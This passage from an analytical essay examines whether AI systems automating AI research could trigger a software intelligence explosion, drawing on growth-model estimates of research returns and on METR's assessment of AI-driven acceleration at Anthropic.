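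Toner and colleagues heard several predictions at the workshop. In one, AI automates a growing share of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and the remaining bottlenecks are soon removed. In another, automation also spreads, but the research yields too little to sustain improvement. In a third, AI never becomes able to do some tasks, and these limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. In a fourth, called the "expanding pie", people keep finding that further progress needs a new kind of contribution from them.

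Recent figures suggest a fast decline in the human share of the work. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February, the model failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October the best models met about two thirds of the marking criteria on a wider set of tasks, and in November the best average was 17 points higher.

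The rise at Anthropic may exaggerate the change in how people spend their time, because it counts tasks that reached level 4, however small the improvement that got them there. Mertens and Thompson (2026) distinguish "crashing waves" of automation, in which abilities jump abruptly, from a "rising tide" of gradual improvement across many tasks. A rising tide could produce Anthropic's numbers if most tasks were just below level 4 in February, since a modest improvement across all of them would have raised many to level 4 at once.

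The tasks that AI has taken over may also be unusually easy to describe and grade. If so, rapid progress on them leads only to the next obstacle. People who expect rapid progress can answer that each past obstacle looked permanent until better tools or models removed it. Toner and colleagues found that both sides could explain away almost any evidence this way. They suggest timing how long AI takes to move from one rung of the ladder to the next, but warn that data about the top rungs may appear only shortly before full automation.

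A company could measure the human share more directly by recording how many hours its staff spend on each improvement that reaches a released model. If those hours halve every year while the improvements stay as valuable, the maximum rate of progress that the same staff can support doubles every year. If the hours hardly fall because people keep moving on to new kinds of work, the number of good researchers will keep limiting AI progress however many copies the company can run.

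## Can better AI and more copies keep speeding each other up?

If AI copies do all the AI research, better software can supply more researchers. For example, if the copies find a way to run their own model on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next improvement. This is the loop behind a software intelligence explosion. But the copies make the easier discoveries first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the supply of copies grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes.

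### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to software research, r, compare the two. They are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. After one doubling of efficiency, the next takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, but twice as many copies are available to do it. If twice as many copies do research twice as fast (λ = 1), the next doubling takes

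2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling that takes 12 months:

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When r is 1, the extra copies exactly make up for the extra difficulty. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Hardly anyone expects software to become infinitely efficient, so the equation has to stop being accurate before then, though it could describe a great deal of progress first. At r = 0.5, software keeps improving, but its efficiency doubles only three times in the first seven years.

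In the growth equation, r is λ/β. For a given r, a λ below 1 makes doubling times change more gradually without moving the threshold. With λ = 0.5 and r = 2, successive doublings take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months.

If software and research input have both grown at steady rates, r also equals software's growth rate divided by research input's. Economists can therefore estimate r from years when people did all the research. Bloom and colleagues' values for β, which assume λ = 1, imply an r of 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the American economy.

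### What past software progress suggests

In Forethought's March 2025 report, Eth and Davidson argued that r is probably above 1 for AI software. They collected measurements of how quickly AI had come to need less computing power for the same performance. In image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Rougher studies over shorter periods found halvings every four to six months in translation and every four months in the board game Go. By contrast, one study of computer algorithms of all kinds found that close to half of the classes had barely improved in decades, so AI has been unusually productive. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models and concluded that AI software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown.

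Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI compares estimates of r in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4, and an estimate from computer chess is 0.83. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got 1.26 from image recognition and 1.89 from language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, excludes 1, and only narrowly. Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree so much mainly because they lack strong evidence.

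These figures also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so they may credit researchers with progress that came from running more experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to correct for this and several other problems. They started from image recognition, which they considered the best data, and adjusted r in five steps:

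| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains can also pay for better models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment has the largest effect. A company that learns to train models twice as efficiently can train a better model instead of a cheaper one. Davidson and Houlden judged, from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that such a gain is worth about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. The hardware adjustment takes into account discoveries that researchers make only because they are the first to work at a new scale.

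Davidson and Houlden's final range is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 percent. Every step in their calculation is a judgement. Without the two upward adjustments, the result would be near 0.4, and progress would slow down from the start. Their case for acceleration therefore requires copies to become more capable as well as more numerous.

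### How much progress could one year hold?

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research at a company. They began with the same 900-fold increase in research labour as in the interviews with five researchers (30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast), but expected software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

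One of their calculations shows why the jump is so much smaller than 900. It gives research labour an exponent of 0.5, because experiments matter too, and sets λ to 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers then multiplies the pace of progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each one 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Extra speed helps more than extra researchers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work.

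After the jump, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches the best possible, which Davidson and Houlden placed between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. They assumed the first system able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸ operations to train, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. They also argued that human learning is far from ideal, since even experts spend only a small part of their lives studying the relevant subject. They admit this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

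In about 60 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year. In about 20 percent, at least ten years' worth did. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT.

Fitting three years of AI progress into one mostly requires that the loop not slow down, while fitting in ten takes either an unusually large initial jump or sustained acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power, so with a fixed stock of chips, three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress. If the initial jump made software progress eight times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, one year would contain four years of AI progress.

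Some of the simplifications make the forecasts too high. Weaker AI systems will probably find many of the easy improvements before any system can do all the research, although a version of the model that allowed for this gave much the same result. The simulations also leave out pauses for safety checks or legal review. But holding the number of chips fixed makes the forecasts too low, because companies would keep buying more.

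### The time each round takes

Copies can start using faster inference software almost immediately, but a better training method helps only once someone has trained a model with it. Eth and Davidson wrote that the two main obstacles to an explosion are these training runs, which can take months, and the shortage of computing power for experiments. But they argued that more efficient methods could also shorten the runs. When Davidson and Houlden had their simulated company use some of its progress to shorten training runs, their conclusions hardly changed.

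*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to its successor. If that time stays at three months, a company gets four generations a year. Each generation could be a bigger improvement than the last, so progress could still accelerate enormously, but it couldn't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrank towards zero. The usual equation misses this limit because it assumes that every small improvement immediately begins speeding up research.

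In the example with r = 2, the sixth doubling would take about two months. If most improvements had to wait for a three-month training run, the equation would be misleading well before the 41 months were over. Progress could still be extremely fast by then.

The essay also notes that if software only increases the number of copies, the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

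### No number of students equals one Radford

If research labour is a single quantity, enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Since this is implausible, Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute, so increasing it is like adding more AI researchers.

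Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the number of people whose work the copies could do, and *h* the share of tasks that still need people. Research output can't exceed the smaller of

*L* + *X*  and  *L* / *h*^(1/(1 − σ)).

The first limit is the total labour available. The second is the most research that *L* people can support when copies do unlimited amounts of everything else. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, rather than how well thinking can replace experiments. At σ = 0, the second limit is *L*/*h*, the simple ceiling described earlier. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the second limit is much higher, for the same reasons as in Benjamin Jones's model.

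Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a tenth of the tasks still need people. The second limit, set by those human tasks, is then the output of about 370,000 researchers. If the copies can do the work of 9,000 people, total output can't exceed that of 10,000 people, so the company needs more copies. If they can do the work of 10 million, the human tasks limit output, and the company needs a model that can do more kinds of work.

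Both limits have to rise fast enough for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people eventually set the pace. If only capability improves, a fixed population of AI researchers spreads itself over more tasks, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input

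capability returns = rate at which *h* shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth in research input]

Each return must be above 1. The efficiency return is the familiar r, measured mainly by the cost of running models rather than training them. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading laboratories rose 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

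Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's "time horizon" measure. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. This horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 timed tasks, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimated capability returns of 3.45.

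That figure is probably too favourable, because METR's tasks have clearer success criteria than much of the research that still needs people. A model may complete ever longer programming tasks without automating 60 percent of that research each time. Tadepalli's 95 percent intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns.

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from ranges for the six inputs:

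| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (a software intelligence explosion) | 49 percent |
| Capability only | 37 percent |
| Efficiency only | 7 percent |
| Neither | 7 percent |

The 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and most of that evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research. The model also omits experiment compute. If Whitfill and Wu's less favourable estimate is right, a company could meet both conditions and still stall because it lacked the compute to test its ideas.

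Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Whether an explosion happened depended above all on how fast AI becomes more efficient to run at a given level of ability. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

Published estimates of that growth differ widely. One estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, is about 3.2-fold a year. Another, based on Gundlach's experiments with older and newer types of model, is only about 9 percent a year because it counts only improvements that help small and large models equally. Tadepalli's central estimate is closer to the faster figures. If it were only about 6 percent lower, the efficiency returns would fall to 1.

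The Radford objection also partly applies to Tadepalli's model, which still treats better work and more work as interchangeable within a single task. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### Loops through the wider economy

A company with a better model also earns more money, which it can spend on chips. Research outside AI could help too, for example by producing better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies both effects. In their model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

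They ran a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give an infinite value, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI took over more tasks fast enough. The loop resembles Karnofsky's Duplicator argument, except that output pays for copies of AI systems instead of people.

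*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, shows that the strengths of the loops add up. The threshold for sustained acceleration is a combined strength of 1, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops have to contribute more than 0.4. A weak software loop therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. The economic loops can work through a single company's revenue as well as through the whole economy, and they are already running at the company level.

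Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop because they require building chip factories and power stations. An explosion that depended on those loops would probably take years rather than months. The six-year simulation also starts from complete automation of software research, so it isn't a forecast from today.

### Is today's loop too weak?

AI already does part of AI research, so economists can try to measure how strong the feedback loop is now. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but doesn't expect a sudden explosion soon.

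Naam argues that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and that impressive gains in AI use produce much smaller gains in research. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also sees no sign that progress is running away. Smith (2026), summarizing this argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, adds that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.

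Naam credits the model behind the essay's main chart to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate is much closer to the threshold. They measured AI ability in points on Epoch AI's general index and estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assumed that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research input had each roughly tripled every year. At that value, the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points double research output, so each point must raise output by about 15 percent. They estimated that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

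At 9 percent per point, doubling software efficiency raises research output by about half, which makes the loop about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. If the loop were only a tenth to a fifth as strong as it needs to be, as Naam believes, and r were still 1, the same doubling would raise research output by just 7 to 15 percent.

The gap depends largely on what counts as more research. The 9 percent is probably somewhat high as a measure of research output, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and finishing code sooner is not the same as making more discoveries. Naam's OpenAI figures on tokens and experiments, described earlier, may instead understate AI's effect, because a count of experiments would miss any help AI gives researchers in choosing better ones. The low count therefore can't show how much too high the 9 percent is.

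### Is the loop getting stronger?

A weak loop today could become strong later. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a note on their work, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on software progress the most uncertain link in the loop and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that the last stages of automation raise research output much more than the early ones do, as the previous section explained.

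Evidence from inside one company also conflicts with Naam's view that progress shows no sign of acceleration. Smith quotes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic, which found that AI progress there had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The report relied on Anthropic's private data and its own measure of ability, so outsiders can't easily check it. Even if AI helped cause the acceleration, the acceleration might not sustain itself. For example, if a company buys more inference compute every year, AI can speed up research even though the feedback loop is too weak to continue without the extra chips.

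Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Progress accelerates at r = 2, for example, even though each doubling of efficiency takes 41 percent more research than the last.

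Dwarkesh Patel gives a different reason to expect the loop to strengthen. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI could not reliably add in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In both fields, developers can check answers and let models practise thousands of times. AI systems can also persist with tedious work and connect ideas from many areas. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030, though Patel accepts that models are less productive now because they learn poorly on the job.

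The comparison is strongest for tasks such as making code run faster, where tests are inexpensive and their results are clear. It is weaker for new training methods, which researchers have to test in large models.

Uneven progress of this kind could produce a burst rather than a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, which research can at most double. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit if AI is good at improving only the steps that use half of a training run's computing power. Progress would look explosive for a while, then slow until AI learned to improve the other steps.

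Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a more general slowdown, in which adding agents and computing power brings more and more friction and repetition. In the growth equation, λ would then fall as copies multiply, and so would r, which equals λ/β. Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers a field can use would have a similar but more abrupt effect.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

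Some of the estimates differ because they describe different moments. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work. Eth, Davidson and Houlden start after AI has taken over all of it. The strength of the loop is r multiplied by the percentage gain in research output from a 1 percent gain in software efficiency:

| Estimate | r | Gain in research from 1 percent better software | Strength |
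|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, if r is 1 | 1 | 0.1–0.2 percent | 0.1–0.2 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 1 | 0.6 percent | 0.6 |
| The same r, with AI doing all research | 1 | 1 percent | 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 1 percent | 1.2 |

One can therefore consistently believe that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself now and that it would sustain itself once AI did all the work. Anyone who believes both still has to estimate how soon AI will take over the remaining work, and can't do so from the historical values of r.

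Even with full automation, people still disagree about r. In the third row, the extra percent of research is just an extra percent of copies, and the loop barely sustains itself. Davidson and Houlden get an r above 1 by also counting improvements in what each copy can do. People who think those improvements are worth little will expect progress to slow down, while those who think one Radford is worth any number of students will expect a much stronger loop once models reach Radford's level.

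Experiments could matter even more. Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and an exponent of 0.5 on research labour, which give r = 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2. The exponent stays at 0.5 in their model however many copies there are, because they set the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute to 1. If the elasticity were slightly lower, at 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), and the two inputs had equal weights before the copies arrived, the exponent would fall as research labour grew. After a fivefold increase in research labour, r would be close to 1. After the 900-fold increase with which their simulations begin, the exponent would be about 0.2 and r about 0.5.

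In that case, full automation would still bring a large one-time jump, but progress would then slow down unless the company added chips. A ρ of −0.2 is within the range Davidson considers most likely, so a fairly small change in one uncertain number can determine whether progress keeps accelerating or slows after the initial jump.

AI companies could narrow these disagreements without revealing how their models work. Tadepalli would most like to know how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task is falling in the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public data on the share spent on running AI systems for research, which pays for the copies.

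## What have AI companies gained so far from running many copies?

According to METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records, the company's models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before. Estimates of how much of this is due to AI range from under half to about four fifths. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on their researchers' code, token use and experiments, but these figures have grown at such different rates that none of them can be used to measure research output.

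### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out a week after the study ended, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its figures.

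The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

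The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The best models now also get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

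METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so the gain so far has come from people working with AI agents.

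Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through the project, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think it disagrees with them, but readers have to trust its judgement.

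The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's own assessments had also changed quickly. In April it described AI's contribution as well short of a doubling, and by late September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### From a doubled pace to ten days in one

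Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Cotra's calculation takes into account that researchers produce only part of AI progress. The growth rate of effective training compute is the sum of the growth rates of computing power and software efficiency. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If the total growth rate doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth, so it must improve three times as fast as before. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in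 it.

Researchers also need experiments to improve software. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and uses the version of the formula in which extra labour always helps (ρ = 0). If experiment compute grows at its usual rate, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year but has improved at 2.8 times its normal rate for the last six months. It is now about 2.7 times what it would have been at the normal rate. If idea difficulty, β, is 0.25, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, keeping up the same pace now takes 28 percent more research output and therefore 64 percent more labour. That raises the range of 4 to 9 to about 7 to 15. Cotra settles on roughly 10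 and calls it very uncertain.

The answer depends heavily on which of METR's figures one starts from. If software used to supply half of all progress, the calculation gives the following, before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

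Cotra finds some support for the tenfold figure in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Kwa (2026), also at METR, cites a 2025 trial in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The developers' inexperience with AI tools explains part of that mistake, but Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience.

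Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinking, reading, typing and holding meetings ten times as fast. This is different from each researcher leading a team of ten. Computers would still run at their normal speed, so a week-long training run would feel to employees like ten weeks. Greenblatt had defined the same measure earlier in the year in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

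### Why this matters for copies

Extra speed helps more than extra researchers, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. With a duplication penalty, λ, of 0.6, a company would need about 46 times as many people to match a staff that works ten times as fast, or 100 times as many if λ is 0.5. Cotra suspects that no amount of hiring would have been enough, and Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers a field can use would imply the same.

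If Cotra's figure is even roughly right, running copies has already given Anthropic a gain it couldn't have got by recruiting. This is plausible because the agents mostly work for people who already know what they want. When a researcher hands a piece of code to an agent and gets it back in ten minutes, the rest of the work that depends on it can continue sooner. A new colleague would need weeks to learn the project and would then want a project of their own.

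But Cotra got the "ten days in one" figure by working backwards from benchmark scores, without counting copies or observing how anyone spent the day. The same figure could come from a few excellent agents for each researcher or from hundreds of mediocre ones, so we can't use it to determine λ for copies.

The result counts against the most pessimistic views of how much experiments limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that if experiment compute were a strict limit, extra labour would have made little difference, yet progress has about doubled. With equal weights and ρ at −1, for example, labour could never more than double the pace of software progress, and 2 is only the bottom of Cotra's range. Milder limits remain possible, because with ρ at −0.2, reaching that range would take 4.5 to 12 times the labour, which is hard to distinguish from Cotra's 4 to 9.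 Davidson therefore considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before, and thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

### Who gets the credit for extra experiments?

Davidson and Cotra both assume that Anthropic's labour grew faster than usual while its computing power did not. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of capability and efficiency appeared in the previous section, disputed this on 28 November in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

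The argument uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

A sensible company adds chips for experiments until another chip would cost more than the progress it brings is worth. If AI makes the researchers *K* times as productive, each chip brings more progress because it is used to test better ideas. If the price of chips stays constant, the company keeps adding them until experiment compute has also risen *K*-fold. Both inputs have then risen by the same factor, so their exponents give their shares of the resulting progress, which are 55 percent for AI and 45 percent for computing power.

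According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the post, Tadepalli divides METR's 80 percent in this ratio, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute. The other 20 percent is unexplained. Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and computing power were.

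The reply also lowers Cotra's estimate. If labour and experiment compute both rise *K*-fold, software progress speeds up *K*-fold, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes only 2 to 3 times the labour. If ideas become harder to find, the figure would be somewhat higher, but still far below ten.

The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is his estimate of the growth in experiment compute, which he inferred from Anthropic's incentives. Extra chips probably don't come at a constant price, since the company has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost of adding chips rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, AI would account for 80 percent of the combined credit for AI and experiment compute. Tadepalli thinks slow reallocation is a poor justification for METR's figure, because Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment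 after a year. He also doubts that labour's exponent could be much above 0.55, because companies spend less on staff than on research computing.

Anthropic's spending raises another difficulty. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers all of the company's computing, including what it uses to serve customers. If compute for experiments had also been growing fourfold a year, an extra two- to threefold increase would mean it grew eight- to twelvefold in one year. Because total spending grew only fourfold, the share for experiments would have had to double or triple while customer demand was also rising. That is possible if the share started small. Anthropic wants AI companies to publish how they divide their computing power, but a single snapshot can't show whether the share for experiments rose.

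Part of the dispute is about how much progress to credit to AI. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them worth running, one can fairly credit AI with the extra progress, as Tadepalli suggests METR may have done. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. If AI accounts for only 44 percent of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR doesn't settle the matter in its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"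 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It calls the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July low but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged that quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

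Kwa estimated how large the real gain might be. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. Suppose also that AI helps only with the code, and that the two halves combine as labour and experiments do in Cotra's calculation. Then eight times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

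Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse replacement for the rest of the work. With σ now standing for how easily one can replace the other, Kwa's equations give:

| σ | Speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50 percent | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 percent | 2.9 |

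If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time to that work as coding gets faster, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day on code, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, output of both could at most double, however fast coding became, so an eightfold increase would be impossible.

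The larger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a job when allowed to use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research labour about 2.1-fold. People also write code they would not have bothered to write before, and some of Anthropic's new code goes into products instead of research. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, with a gain below 2-fold unlikely. Others at METR disagree. Kwa quotes a colleague, Nate Rush, who thinks the true increase in useful code could be as low as 2.5-fold, which would make researchers only about 1.6 times as productive.

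Kwa's estimate is from July and covers only help with code, so it doesn't contradict a higher figure for October. It does suggest how far Anthropic still had to go in the spring. If experiment compute grows at its usual rate, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 implies that a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain.

### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

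Token use is a closer measure of how much work copies do than the amount of code is. In the OpenAI figures that Naam cited, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, another tenfold increase in tokens would come with about 25 percent more experiments.

The 124-fold increase started from a low base, which may be why the return on running more copies looks so poor. Suppose agents at first did 1 percent as much work as the human researchers. After a 124-fold increase they would do 1.24 times as much as the researchers, and total research labour would have risen only 2.2-fold. If they had started at 10 percent, it would have risen about 12-fold. We therefore can't infer much about research labour from the growth in token use unless we know how much work the agents did at the start.

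Even allowing for the chips that experiments need, the 1.6 is lower than one would expect if OpenAI's researchers, like the one at Anthropic, could now try ten ideas where they used to try one. Perhaps OpenAI's researchers had a worse shortage of chips, or the ten ideas were small enough that OpenAI wouldn't count each as an experiment.

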